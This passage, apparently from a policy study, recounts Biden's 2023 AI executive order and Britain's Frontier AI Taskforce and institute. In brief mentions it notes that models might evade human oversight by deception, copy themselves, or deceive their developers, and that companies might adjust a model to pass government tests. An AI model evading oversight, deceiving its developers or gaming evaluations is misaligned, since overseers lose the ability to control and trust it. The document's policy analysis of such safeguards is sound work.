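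Companies also had access to the president. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, hosted a fundraiser for Biden's re-election campaign, which Biden attended the day before he met AI experts in San Francisco (Boak, 2023). This is evidence of access, but not evidence that Microsoft gained anything from it.

### RAND and the reporting rules

RAND, which Matheny led and Open Philanthropy partly funded, helped officials prepare the order. The week before the signing, Matheny told colleagues at an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had "informed" new export controls and a "key executive action" that he expected from the White House, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

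Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, made a stronger version of the claim in a 2024 letter to Matheny. He cited a December 2023 Politico article, which reported that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and worked especially on section 4, which contains the safety rules. He added that the order included all six recommendations that Jeff Alstott of RAND had made to a Senate subcommittee in September 2023. A RAND spokesperson had described the organisation's work as initial recommendations for some provisions, which Cruz dismissed in the letter as an attempt to minimise it.

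Cruz is a hostile source who thought the order was part of a plan to censor Americans, and he wrongly described Open Philanthropy as the charitable arm of the AI companies. But Matheny, who had reason to be accurate when he spoke to his own staff, confirmed that RAND contributed. It is less clear how much. Alstott's recommendations may have matched the order because RAND persuaded officials, or because he already knew what his former colleagues were planning.

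Even so, this is the best evidence that well-placed allies shaped what the White House did in 2023. The rules on computing clusters and model weights were too technical for voters to have demanded them, and labour and civil rights groups were asking for other things. RAND had people who understood these subjects and were already known to White House officials. But Alstott's April plan would have required companies to seek permission to work on the most advanced models, while the order only required them to report. Buchanan told Washington AI Network that the administration was using its existing powers "to the fullest" and that only Congress could give it more power to compel. The lack of a licensing law may therefore explain why the order stopped at reporting.

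### What companies had to report

The reporting duty relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. The order gave the commerce secretary 90 days to require reports from companies that were developing, or showed that they intended to develop, a "dual-use foundation model".

The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defines this as a model trained on broad data, usually without human labelling, with at least tens of billions of parameters and many possible uses. It must also perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health, or be easy to modify so that it does. The three examples of such risks are:

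- making it much easier for people without expertise to create chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- finding and exploiting weaknesses in many computer systems automatically;
- evading human control or oversight "through means of deception or obfuscation".

The last of these put the advocates' fear of losing control of AI into an official American definition. Like self-replication in the July commitments, it is a more distinctive sign of their influence than the mention of weapons. A dangerous model still met the definition if its developer added safeguards.

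Companies had to describe their current and planned training and how they protected it from sophisticated attackers. They also had to report who owned and held a model's weights, how they secured the weights, the results of red-team tests, and what they had done to reduce the dangers.

NIST, the government's standards institute, was to write guidance on red-teaming. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on whether a model could help with biological weapons, discover software flaws, influence real or virtual events, or replicate itself. The July commitments had also covered self-replication, but the order let the government demand the results.

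The order required companies to hand over their test results, but it didn't ban the release of a model that did badly. Before NIST published its guidance, a company that hadn't tested for one of the listed dangers had no result to report for it. Buchanan therefore overstated the order's effect when he described it as making companies "make sure what you're developing is safe". The reporting requirement gave officials information they could act on later, perhaps by asking Congress for stronger powers.

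### The computing thresholds

The commerce secretary was to decide which models and clusters of linked machines the rules covered. Until then, the order used compute thresholds, applying the rules to models trained with more than a set total number of arithmetic operations and to clusters above a set speed.

| What the rule covered | Threshold | Who had to report |
|---|---|---|
| General models | More than 10^26 operations in training | The developer |
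| Models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA | More than 10^23 operations in training | The developer |
| Computing clusters | A theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, in one data centre with links faster than 100 gigabits per second | Whoever acquired, built or owned the cluster |
| Foreign customers of American cloud companies | More than 10^26 operations, on a cluster like the one above | The cloud company, once Commerce had made regulations |

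A cluster exactly at its reporting threshold could perform 10^26 operations, the threshold for models, in a million seconds (less than 12 days) at its theoretical maximum speed. At 40 per cent of that speed, which is closer to what developers achieve, it would need about a month. The government could therefore learn where someone could train a very large model before anyone had trained it. Advocates had called for tracking of large pools of computing power in their pause letter, and the July commitments included no similar duty.

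The general threshold was high compared with the computing power used to train models already in use. Companies seldom publish that figure, but the research group Epoch AI estimates it from hardware, training time and model size. The table compares some of its rough estimates with the threshold.

| Model | Announced | Estimated operations | Compared with 10^26 | Covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | About a fifth | No |
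| Google's Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 5 × 10^25 | About half | No |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 4 × 10^25 | About two-fifths | No |
| xAI's Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4–5 × 10^26 | Four to five times | Yes |

GPT-4 would have needed nearly five times as much computation to fall under the rule. Even if the true figures were double Epoch AI's estimates, GPT-4 would still have been exempt, though Gemini Ultra would have been on the borderline. Grok 3 was well above the threshold. xAI released it a month after President Donald Trump revoked the order, but companies also had to report planned and current training, even if they never released the model, so xAI could have had to report Grok 3 while preparing it.

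A numerical threshold was easier to apply than the July commitments' standard, which compared new models with the most powerful existing ones. A company can calculate its computing budget before training, when it may not know how capable the model will be. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger. Better methods might produce a dangerous model with less computation, and a very large model might be harmless. The order allowed for this by requiring the commerce secretary to update the conditions regularly.

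The biological threshold was a thousand times lower. A specialised model can learn a lot about genes or proteins with far less computation than a general chatbot needs, and the design of pathogens was among the dangers that most worried both the advocates and security officials. But the threshold applied equally to a model that might help design a virus and one that only helped develop medicines.

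The cloud rules relied on a different law. The White House told Congress that they came under emergency powers against foreign cyberattacks. The Commerce Department was to propose regulations requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. It was also to propose rules ensuring that foreign resellers of American cloud services checked their customers' identities. The measures would help track computing power, as the advocates wanted, but they also addressed an older concern about foreigners using American machines for hacking.

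### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Laboratories can buy custom-made DNA and related molecules from commercial suppliers. Someone with a design for a dangerous virus, perhaps made with AI's help, might buy the parts this way. The executive order therefore tried to make suppliers check who their customers were and what sequences they were buying.

The order used research funding to get suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen their orders. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had 180 days to set up a screening framework, including a way to identify dangerous sequences. NIST was to work with the industry on technical specifications. Within another 180 days, agencies that funded life sciences research were to require their grantees to buy only from suppliers that followed the framework, as far as the law allowed. The Department of Homeland Security was to test whether the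 screening worked.

A supplier could refuse to screen, but it would risk losing customers with federal grants. Privately funded buyers could still use such a supplier. Even so, this was one of the order's more practical safety measures, because it put an obstacle between a dangerous design and a physical weapon, whichever AI model someone had used. The same part of the order commissioned a National Academies study of AI and biosecurity, and a Homeland Security report to the president with recommendations for regulating models that might help create weapons.

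### NIST and the US AI Safety Institute

The order gave NIST 270 days, until 26 July 2024, to write guidelines for developing AI safely and for red-teaming it. NIST also had to extend its AI Risk Management Framework to generative AI and begin developing ways to evaluate dangerous capabilities. The Department of Energy was to build tools for testing whether a model could produce nuclear, biological or chemical threats.

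On 1 November, two days after the signing, Vice President Harris announced a US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department set up within NIST. Section 4 of the order doesn't mention the institute, but Buchanan said it "came out of the executive order", and the institute took on much of the testing work the order had given to NIST. Elizabeth Kelly moved from the White House to lead it. Nover's *Biden preaches AI safety* reports that the government also formed a consortium of about 200 organisations to work with the institute.

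Buchanan explained in June 2024 that the institute would first publish guidance on matters such as testing a model for biological risks. Commerce would then use the guidance to decide what to ask companies to report under the Defense Production Act. The power to demand answers belonged to another part of the department, the Bureau of Industry and Security. The institute could test models before release only because companies had promised it early access.

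A permanent office that studied dangerous capabilities was a more lasting gain for the advocates than a sympathetic speech. It was also a structural change, which Meyer and Minkoff distinguish from signals. But it was a weak regulator because it depended on the companies' cooperation.

### How much of the order served the advocates

Safety was only a small part of the order. Stanford HAI's *By the Numbers* counted 150 requirements in all. By a rough count, section 4 contains 32 separate instructions, about a fifth of that total. Of these, 18 deal with model testing, reporting, biological and other weapons, and openly released models, or about 12 per cent of the 150. The rest cover ordinary cybersecurity, infrastructure, labelling, federal data and military AI. These shares are approximate because Stanford may have divided some instructions differently.

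The order's eight guiding principles give a similar picture.

| Aim | Principles out of eight | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and security | 1 | Reporting duties, red-team guidance, DNA screening |
| Civil rights, consumer protection and privacy | 3 | Action against discrimination in housing, health care and hiring |
| Labour | 1 | A "seat at the table" for workers, including through collective bargaining |
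| Innovation, competition and immigration | 1 | Research computing, action against dominant firms, easier visas |
| Government's own use of AI, and leadership abroad | 2 | Recruiting specialists, work with allies |

Immigration accounted for 13 instructions by the same count, close to the advocates' 18. The order told agencies to speed up visa applications for AI specialists and consider letting more of them renew their visas without leaving the country. This suited technology companies and universities that wanted to hire from abroad. On competition, the order told agencies to stop dominant firms from using their control of chips, computing power and data against smaller rivals, and encouraged the Federal Trade Commission to consider using its powers.

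The advocates' provisions were a small part of the order, but they included some of the few that compelled private companies to do anything. Many of the other instructions asked agencies only to study a subject or consider a change, so counting instructions understates what the advocates gained. Akin Gump's *President Biden Issues Long-Awaited Artificial Intelligence (AI) Executive Order* told the law firm's clients that the order was aimed mainly at federal agencies, and gave the reports on dual-use models as an example of what the order required from companies.

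The civil rights groups' part of the order was larger, and much of it relied on existing laws against discrimination. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who had helped write the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, told Boak and O'Brien that AI in policing and at the border remained one of the hardest problems for the government. The order was easier for Democrats to support because it included something for every group, and the safety advocates benefited from being part of it.

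### Objections and replies

Cruz made the fullest case that Biden had gone too far. He wrote that the order let officials monitor every company that was developing, or even considering, an AI model, but he ignored the thresholds, which left out nearly every company. He also feared that officials would use "safety" standards to control speech. Section 4 offers little support for that fear, because the red-team reports were to concentrate on weapons, hacking and self-replication. But Harris had publicly described disinformation as one of AI's great dangers, and the phrase about tools that "influence real or virtual events" was vague enough that a later administration might have read it more broadly.

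The use of the Defense Production Act could also be criticised because Congress had passed it to secure supplies for national defence, not to supervise software. Buchanan himself called it a "wartime authority". But the administration used the Act only to request information, and justified the request by the needs of national defence and critical infrastructure. The same argument would have been much weaker for licensing. CNAS's *Biden Took the First Step With AI Commitments* (2023) called on Congress to follow the order with legislation.

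Cruz also thought the rules would protect established companies. Suspicion was reasonable. Keegan (2023) wrote in *The Problems Biden's AI Order Must Address* that some executives had "practically begged for regulation", and Matheny was a member of the trust that helps oversee Anthropic while RAND was advising on the order. But the reporting duty fell on companies that could afford to train the very largest models and spared their smaller rivals, whereas regulatory capture would usually do the opposite. The duty could have become a burden on newcomers if computing power grew cheaper and nobody raised the threshold.

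The order did not restrict publishing model weights, but developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, had particular reason to worry. The definition covered models that people could easily modify to do dangerous things, and a company that publishes its weights cannot then keep them secure or stop others from removing the safeguards. The order cited both "substantial benefits to innovation" and security risks, and gave Commerce 270 days to consult the public and report to the president. Developers could not know in 2023 what the consultation would lead to. The burden was light in practice, as Meta's largest open model of 2024 was also well below the general threshold.

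Other critics thought that the order would achieve too little. Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank friendly to the industry, saw "a huge gap between goals and reality" (ITIF, *White House Offers a New Strategy for AI — and Picks New Fights*, 2023). Daniel Ho of Stanford pointed out that Washington had struggled to carry out earlier orders on AI (Stanford Law School, *The politics of Biden's vast new AI order*). Triolo and Perera found few concrete measures in the order (*White House Lays Down Marker with Executive Order on AI*, 2023). Paul Scharre of CNAS, by contrast, called it "a significant step forward" for AI safety.

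Buchanan said in June 2024 that agencies had met every deadline so far. He was speaking for the administration, and many of the deadlines were for reports and guidelines, which are easier to deliver than changes in how companies behave. His claim still answers Ho's worry that agencies would neglect the work, but not the doubt about how long the work would last. A RAND paper of April 2024, which Cruz quoted in his letter, warned that a new president could overturn the order and urged Congress to consider more permanent laws.

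## Sunak's change of course and the Frontier AI Taskforce

In March 2023, British ministers planned to leave the development of AI alone and supervise only its uses. But by September they were paying a team of researchers to work out how to test frontier models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Biden's executive order compelled a few companies to report on their most powerful models, but British ministers took no such powers in 2023.

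### The white paper of March 2023

On 29 March, the day the pause letter became public, the UK government published *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), a white paper, or formal statement of planned policy. It proposed five principles for AI and left existing regulators to apply them in their own fields. The technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, wrote in the foreword about better public services, good jobs and new skills, and about making Britain the best place in the world to build, test and use AI.

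In a statement to Parliament in September 2023, *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update*, the government summarised the white paper as five principles and a promise to monitor AI risks. The statement did not mention extinction or loss of control.

In *From Turing to Tomorrow*, Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) trace the approach to 2017, when Theresa May's government promised "agile" regulation. Boris Johnson's government renamed it "pro-innovation" after Brexit. In a July 2022 policy paper, the government asked regulators to concentrate on "high-risk concerns rather than hypothetical or low risks", which gave them little reason to consider the risk of human extinction.

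Ministers had heard of the worst fears about AI, though. In 2019 Johnson asked the United Nations General Assembly whether AI would mean helpful robots or "pink-eyed terminators". A section near the end of his government's 2021 National AI Strategy proposed future work on catastrophic dangers. Ritchie and colleagues found that Johnson's speech did not immediately lead to any policy. They wrote for GovAI, which had a stake in the argument, but the documents they quote are public.

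*Artificial intelligence regulation in the United Kingdom* (2023), a scholarly assessment published that May, found some merit in relying on regulators who knew their own sectors, but raised greater concern about the government's growing emphasis on promoting innovation through weaker checks. In *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI*, Hayward explained that ministers hesitated to create legal duties or a new regulator for fear of stifling the industry.

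### Ian Hogarth's essay

About two weeks after the white paper, the *Financial Times* published an essay by Ian Hogarth, an investor who had backed more than 50 AI start-ups since 2014. *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (Hogarth, 2023) describes a dinner in London that February. Hogarth asked a prominent researcher how far away artificial general intelligence was, meaning a system that can do any task humans can. "It's possible from now onwards", the researcher replied. Hogarth went home thinking about his four-year-old, and became angry that a few private companies could make decisions about building such a system without democratic oversight.

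He used "God-like AI" to mean a superintelligent system that learns by itself and can transform the world around it. He thought such a system could make humans obsolete or destroy them. He wrote that the computing power used to train AI models had grown by a factor of one hundred million in ten years, while very little work was still being done on alignment, the attempt to give AI systems goals that match human values. In his survey for 2021, he had found fewer than 100 alignment researchers at the main laboratories. Alignment researchers made up 2 per cent of DeepMind's staff and about 7 per cent of OpenAI's.

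Hogarth's remedies went far beyond anything the government was considering:

- He wanted two sets of rules. Narrow AI tools would go through something like the approval process for new drugs, and attempts at God-like AI would face controls like those on research that makes viruses more dangerous.
- In a thought experiment he called "The Island", experts could try to build God-like AI only in one highly secure facility, and all other attempts would be illegal. He compared it to Cern, the intergovernmental physics laboratory.
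- Governments should use 2023 to take control of access to the most advanced chips.
- Legislators should question AI executives under oath and ask for a complete record of the security problems they had found in their models.

He expected that only a catastrophe would make governments pay attention. Two months later the British government put him in charge of its AI taskforce. Nothing published shows that the essay got him the job, but ministers could hardly have misunderstood his views. The essay also disclosed that he had signed the pause letter. The government never adopted the Island or the controls on chips, but it did act on his complaint that nobody outside the companies could properly examine their systems.

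### The meeting of 24 May

TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) describes Sunak and his officials meeting Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei across the cabinet table. The conversation began politely with what AI could do for the British economy, but Sunak then surprised the executives by saying he wanted to talk about the risks. According to two people with knowledge of the meeting, he asked why they had signed a declaration that ranked AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

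That detail is puzzling, because the Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement six days later. Sunak may have already known of it, since Dan Hendrycks had circulated it among the companies before publication. Or the two people may have merged separate conversations when they recalled them more than a year later.

TIME also reports that Sunak invited the three men to a summit planned for November and persuaded each to let the government test new models before release. The UK Government statement mentions neither. It says Britain was "well placed to lead the international discussion" on safety and defends the white paper as a deliberately agile response. Sunak had therefore taken up a new risk while keeping his existing policy on regulation. Two days later he met Sundar Pichai, the head of Google's parent company. According to the UK government's *PM meeting with Sundar Pichai*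 (2023), they discussed growth in the industry and Britain's ambition to be a "science and technology superpower".

Sunak announced the promise of access on 12 June, in a speech to a technology conference in London. He said that "leading on AI also means leading on AI safety", and cited warnings of extreme risks from AI's own pioneers, rather than voters' fears, as his reason. This supports the view that eminent scientists and executives mattered more to him than general alarm, though a politician talking to technologists had good reason to flatter their pioneers.

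### Sunak's possible motives

Sunak had studied business at Stanford, close to Silicon Valley, and he liked to present himself as a prime minister who understood technology. At the June conference he said his government "gets it". His interest in technology helps explain why he gave AI so much of his time, but not why he turned to safety, because an enthusiast could just as easily have kept focusing on growth and start-ups.

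A second possible motive, the wish for an international role after Brexit, can explain why Sunak chose an international summit and a research body over a law, but not why he acted in 2023. A House of Lords committee had suggested in 2018 that Britain become an international convenor on AI ethics, and in 2021 the then technology secretary, Oliver Dowden, wrote that leaving the European Union gave the country "a fresh opportunity to set the global path for digital regulation". Britain could not match American companies, the size of the European market or Chinese spending, but it had DeepMind, strong universities and a tradition of research on AI risk, so it could plausibly lead on safety. But ministers had wanted such a role since the referendum, and for years they had pursued it by promising light regulation.

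The evidence that Sunak was motivated by his legacy is mostly circumstantial. He had to hold an election by January 2025, and his party was far behind in the polls. He could finish a summit and set up an institute before then. No document from the time shows him reasoning this way, and the same motive could explain almost any prominent project he might have chosen.

There is better evidence of real concern. If TIME's sources are right, Sunak raised the dangers in a private meeting whose participants were happy to talk about growth. He also gave up one of his closest officials, Ollie Ilott, who left his job running Sunak's domestic private office to become the Taskforce's director. But Sunak did not ask Parliament for any power over the companies, which is odd for someone who believed their products might threaten human survival. Officials could reply that nobody yet knew enough to write a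 good law, and Donelan later made a similar argument.

Sunak may have had all four motives. Concern prompted by the events of that spring fits the timing best, and he probably chose his response because he wanted Britain to lead. For political opportunity theory, his reasons matter less than his readiness to act personally, which is strong evidence of executive openness.

### How the Taskforce turned to safety

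The government committed £100 million to a Foundation Model Taskforce in April, before the Downing Street meeting and Hogarth's appointment. At first, ministers mainly wanted Britain to use foundation models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT.

| Date in 2023 | Name | Purpose, as the government described it |
|---|---|---|
| April | Foundation Model Taskforce | To help Britain adopt "the next generation of safe AI" |
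| 24 May | Foundation Model Taskforce | To advance AI capability and improve public services, and to develop approaches to safety |
| 18 June | Foundation Model Taskforce | To carry out safety research before the summit, while seizing the opportunities of the technology |
| 7 September | Frontier AI Taskforce | To evaluate risk at the frontier of AI |
| 2 November | AI Safety Institute | To "minimise surprise" from rapid and unexpected advances in AI |

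Neil Lawrence, a professor of machine learning at Cambridge, had seen the earlier version of the Taskforce. On 12 September, he told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that he had chaired a group to collect ideas for it. Some of the ideas involved working with government call centres, he said, and none were about defence (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). By then, Hogarth was describing the Taskforce largely in terms of national security.

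Hogarth said the prime minister had told him to build a research team quickly and work out the right "guardrails" for the technology. He denied having dropped the search for opportunities and described the issue as "a sequencing challenge", with the Taskforce dealing with the most urgent dangers first. The government's statement to Parliament a week later still listed uses of AI in public services among the Taskforce's tasks.

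The statement of 24 May already mentioned safety, so the shift towards it did not start with Hogarth. He took it much further, and the taskforce's new name in September made it official. The change also fits the advocates' aims better than it fits public opinion, because a team that helped call centres would have been easier to explain to voters than one that tested unreleased models.

### A start-up under civil service rules

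The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* named the Vaccine Taskforce as the model for the new taskforce. The Vaccine Taskforce had secured Britain's supply of COVID-19 vaccines under another investor, Kate Bingham. Ministers wanted the same speed and "delegated authority", which let the chair make decisions without waiting for the usual approvals.

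The comparison was imperfect because Hogarth's team had to invent its tests, and no trial could show whether a clean result meant that a model was safe. The Vaccine Taskforce had to buy a product, and clinical trials showed whether it worked.

His freedom was also narrower than the comparison implied. Hogarth reported jointly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. The first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), published on 7 September, calls the Taskforce "a start-up inside government" but explains that it functioned as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT's most senior civil servant answered for the Taskforce's money, DSIT ministers answered to Parliament, and the Treasury controlled the Taskforce's spending as it did the rest of the department's. Hogarth did have direct access to Sunak and, in Ilott, a director who knew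 how Downing Street worked.

Peers asked twice how he would spend the £100 million. He said most of the spending so far had gone on recruiting researchers, but he gave no budget. Companies, he said, were offering the researchers ten times as much to stay. Baroness Harding, who had run England's COVID testing programme, replied that £100 million would still pay for quite a lot of researchers.

### What the progress reports counted

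Hogarth proposed measuring progress by the combined years his researchers had spent working on frontier AI. When he arrived in June, DSIT employed about 1,500 civil servants but only one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had three years of experience. Donelan had recruited Rajkumar, and Hogarth credited him with having "materially influenced" the government's investment in AI safety.

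| Measure | June | Early September | 30 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined frontier experience | 3 years | More than 50 years | 150 years |
| Frontier researchers | 1 | 10 | Not stated |
| Partner organisations | None announced | 4 main partners, plus work with RAND and Redwood Research | 11 |
| Advisory board | None announced | 7 members | No new members announced |

The figure of ten researchers comes from Hogarth's evidence to the Lords, and the other figures come from the two progress reports. In the second, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) said it had tripled its research team's capacity in seven weeks. If the average stayed at the five years of experience per person that the September figures imply, 150 years would mean about 30 researchers.

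The taskforce's recruits are good evidence that the government could attract people it had previously lacked. Some came from DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, including Jade Leung, who had led work on the governance of advanced AI at OpenAI. Others came from Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, research groups close to the advocates. The department, which had depended on one doctoral student, could now question a company's claims with some authority.

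Years of experience measure only the expertise a team has hired, and a single veteran can raise the total. Neither report says whether part-time staff counted in full, and the research director, Yarin Gal, kept his post at Oxford. The starting figure covered one department, so it left out any specialists in the intelligence agencies or the publicly funded Alan Turing Institute. The totals also did not show how many models the team had tested, what it had found, or whether any company had changed a model as a result. Eighteen weeks was perhaps too soon for such results, and the Taskforce planned to demonstrate its first research at the Bletchley summit.

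The Taskforce's choice of partners is clearer evidence of whose ideas had reached the government. ARC Evals had tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic to see whether they could copy themselves and survive without human help. Apollo Research, which joined in October, looked for models that deceive their developers. The Center for AI Safety, which published the extinction statement, agreed to help the Taskforce work with other scientists. Jeff Alstott, whose team at RAND was also a partner, had spent April promoting licences for AI in Washington and was helping the British government by September. Open Philanthropy partly funded some of these organisations, including RAND. But the partners also included Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity company, and the Collective Intelligence Project, which worked on public participation in decisions about AI.

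Three of the advisory board's seven members were security officials, including Anne Keast-Butler, the head of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. The others were Yoshua Bengio; Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher and one of the best-known alignment specialists; Matt Clifford, the vice-chair; and Helen Stokes-Lampard, a family doctor. The security officials gave the advocates' concerns more standing than any open letter could, and they had classified knowledge that outside researchers lacked.

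Baroness Harding pointed out that the board had no ethicist and nobody from civil society. She noted that Britain's widely admired rules on embryo research had come from a committee led by a philosopher, Mary Warnock. Hogarth asked for patience, mentioned Stokes-Lampard, and argued that a start-up that tries to do everything tends to do nothing. In October he recruited Rumman Chowdhury, an expert on AI's social harms, which partly addressed the criticism.

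Ben Brooks of Stability AI objected to the focus on frontier models. He told the committee that two, three or perhaps four companies near San Francisco made such models, while France was putting €40 million into open-source development and €500 million into wider innovation. Stability AI made open models and stood to gain from that sort of spending. Lawrence worried that a separate central team can absorb expertise quickly but struggles to spread it through the rest of government.

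### Hogarth's investments

Hogarth had written in April that he owned a small stake in Anthropic, one of the companies whose models the Taskforce would test. According to DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, he also had investments in Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI that fell directly within its scope. The department dealt with them in several ways:

1. He sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera at their value in June 2023, when he became chair, so that he would not profit from anything that happened afterwards.
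2. He kept his shares in Stability AI but arranged to receive no personal gain from them.
3. He sold his stake in Faculty, another AI company, although officials had judged it outside the Taskforce's scope. Faculty had become one of the Taskforce's partners by October.
4. He agreed to stay out of purchasing decisions that involved companies in which he had an interest, and not to share confidential information with outside businesses.

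Hogarth was unpaid as chair and continued to work at Plural, his investment fund. He promised to take no part in the fund's decisions on companies within the Taskforce's scope.

Fixing the price at June 2023 was a strict condition, because AI companies were rising quickly in value and Hogarth bore the cost. In 2023, however, outsiders could not check any of this. Baroness Stowell, who chaired the Lords committee, urged the government to publish the arrangements, and Hogarth told her that he welcomed scrutiny. Munby, the department's top civil servant, replied on 19 October that the agreement was commercially sensitive (Munby, 2023). She wrote that officials "are putting in place" measures for each holding, so the work was unfinished four months after Hogarth started. The department's register now gives the details.

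Selling shares could not end Hogarth's friendships in the industry, but someone without such contacts would have found it much harder to recruit from it. The wider problem of industry ties persists. In 2026 Clifford resigned as chair of the research agency ARIA after a controversy over his taking a lobbying role with Anthropic, according to a letter to ministers, *Resignation of Matt Clifford as Chair of ARIA*. The controversy is not evidence about his conduct in 2023, when he had no known role at Anthropic.

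### Access without legal power

The companies had promised "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety purposes. Officials had negotiated that wording but had not agreed with the companies what it meant in practice. According to TIME, a small team in Downing Street was trying to settle the details after Sunak had announced the deal.

The government first asked for the models' weights, which would have let it study their inner workings. The companies refused, because the weights were their most valuable property and other governments might demand the same. Officials soon decided they could run the tests they wanted through an ordinary chat interface. They dropped the request and privately admitted it had been a mistake.

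Secrecy was still a problem. If the tests ran on a company's computers, its staff could watch them and perhaps adjust a model to pass. The government also could not type classified information into a private company's system. Under the eventual compromise, the companies kept no logs of the tests and did not ask individual testers to identify themselves. The testers used harmless substitutes for secret material. Geoffrey Irving, who became the institute's chief scientist, explained that a model able to give detailed advice on growing a safe virus could do the same for a dangerous one.

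These negotiations took months. In its September progress report, the Taskforce said that companies had committed to "deep model access" so that its researchers would not be constrained. In its second report, at the end of October, it said that it was still working with the companies to secure this access. At the Bletchley summit, Sunak announced that governments would get early access to new models, but Perrigo (2023), in *Inside the U.K.'s AI Safety Summit*, found few details.

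By January 2025 British officials had tested 16 models under the arrangement, including at least three leading models before their release: Google's Gemini Ultra, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The tests of Gemini Ultra found no significant new risks. Irving acknowledged that such tests could reveal dangers but could not certify that a model was safe. The institute often kept its findings private, so outsiders seldom learned whether a company had acted on them.

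The companies could have refused all of this. They agreed to a form of testing that put little burden on them, gave them the benefit of the state's knowledge of weapons and hacking, and let them say that someone else had checked their work. The government gave way when it asked for something they valued. Company interests therefore explain the terms of access well, but Sunak made the request and obtained a promise that no other government had.

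### From taskforce to institute

Sunak announced on 26 October that an AI Safety Institute would continue the Taskforce's work. A week later, Donelan told the Lords committee that the change was a move to "a more permanent structure" (Donelan, 2023, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*). Hogarth remained chair, Ilott became director, and the new body kept the Taskforce's staff and £100 million. TIME estimated that this sum was about ten times the budget of the institute's American counterpart.

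Donelan gave three reasons for doing this work inside government. Companies' own safety research had no common standard, only governments could safely run tests that required secret knowledge, and ministers could not make good rules for a technology they did not understand. She said the institute was "not a regulator" and would not decide what the government regulated. She also expected safer AI to encourage British businesses to adopt it, so the original taskforce's aim survived in a reduced form.

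The institute was a more secure gain for the advocates than the Taskforce, which depended heavily on one prime minister's interest. It survived Sunak's defeat in the July 2024 election and was renamed in 2025. According to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, in 2026 it was the only body outside the United States that Anthropic allowed to assess Claude Mythos, a model the company had considered too dangerous to release. That June, in a debate recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a member of Parliament asked for a law that would let the institute delay or block the launch of a dangerous model. The minister replied that the institute had tested Mythos before release and had helped advise British companies on the risks. The institute still relied on developers' cooperation for access.

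## The Bletchley Park summit

On 1 and 2 November 2023, about 150 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society met at Bletchley Park, where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. Sunak's Taskforce had given the British government some expertise on frontier AI, and he wanted the summit to persuade other governments to take the technology's dangers seriously. The summit and its preparations had five results, none of them legally binding: a joint declaration, a set of company safety policies, an arrangement for testing new models, a scientific report and a series of further summits.

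### Planning the summit

Sunak announced the summit on 7 June, the day before he met Biden at the White House. In the UK government's press release, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, ministers cited the experts' extinction statement as part of the case for a summit, within eight days of its publication. The statement may not have prompted the decision, though, because TIME's sources said Sunak had already invited three AI chief executives in May. Two of them, Hassabis and Amodei, praised the plan in the press release, so they evidently did not see it as a threat to their companies.

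In June, Sunak hoped for a global regulator based in Britain and an international research centre modelled on CERN, according to ITV News' *UK to host first global summit on AI safety, Rishi Sunak announces* (2023), but the summit created neither.

On 10 August the government named Matt Clifford and Jonathan Black to represent the prime minister in the preparations. Clifford was an investor who was already advising the Taskforce, and Black was a former deputy national security adviser who had been Britain's chief negotiator at the G7 and G20. The government noted that very few people from the private sector had held a diplomatic role like Clifford's. It still had no final date or guest list that day, and Akin Gump's *UK "Global AI Summit" Update* (2023) observed that it was unclear who in government was in charge or what the summit was supposed to produce.

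The government published five objectives on 4 September. It wanted participants to agree on the risks of frontier AI, set up a process for international cooperation, and discuss what companies should do to make their models safer. It also wanted them to find subjects for joint research and to show how safe AI could benefit people around the world. Formal talks with other countries and the companies began that week, which left about two months to reach agreement.

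### Why the organisers chose frontier AI

Clifford explained the summit's narrow subject to members of Parliament on 8 November, in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). He called the period "the calm before the storm". OpenAI had reportedly spent about $60 million training GPT-4, he said, and he expected companies to release models in 2024 that had cost 10 to 100 times as much. He said that more investment generally produced more capable models, but that even the developers could not predict what a particular model would be able to do.

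The choice also suited a government that did not want to pass an AI law. Emran Mian, a senior official at the technology department, told the committee that existing regulators could deal with most harms from the use of AI, and that the gap was in frontier safety. Clifford thought the few companies building unusually powerful models should face extra scrutiny, while the government left smaller businesses alone. A summit on every harm from AI would have made it harder for Sunak to avoid questions about Britain's lack of legislation.

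### The guest list

Clifford said in early October that only about 100 people would attend, because the venue was small and the organisers wanted a focused discussion. He planned to divide the places roughly between ministers, chief executives, academics and civil society, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023).

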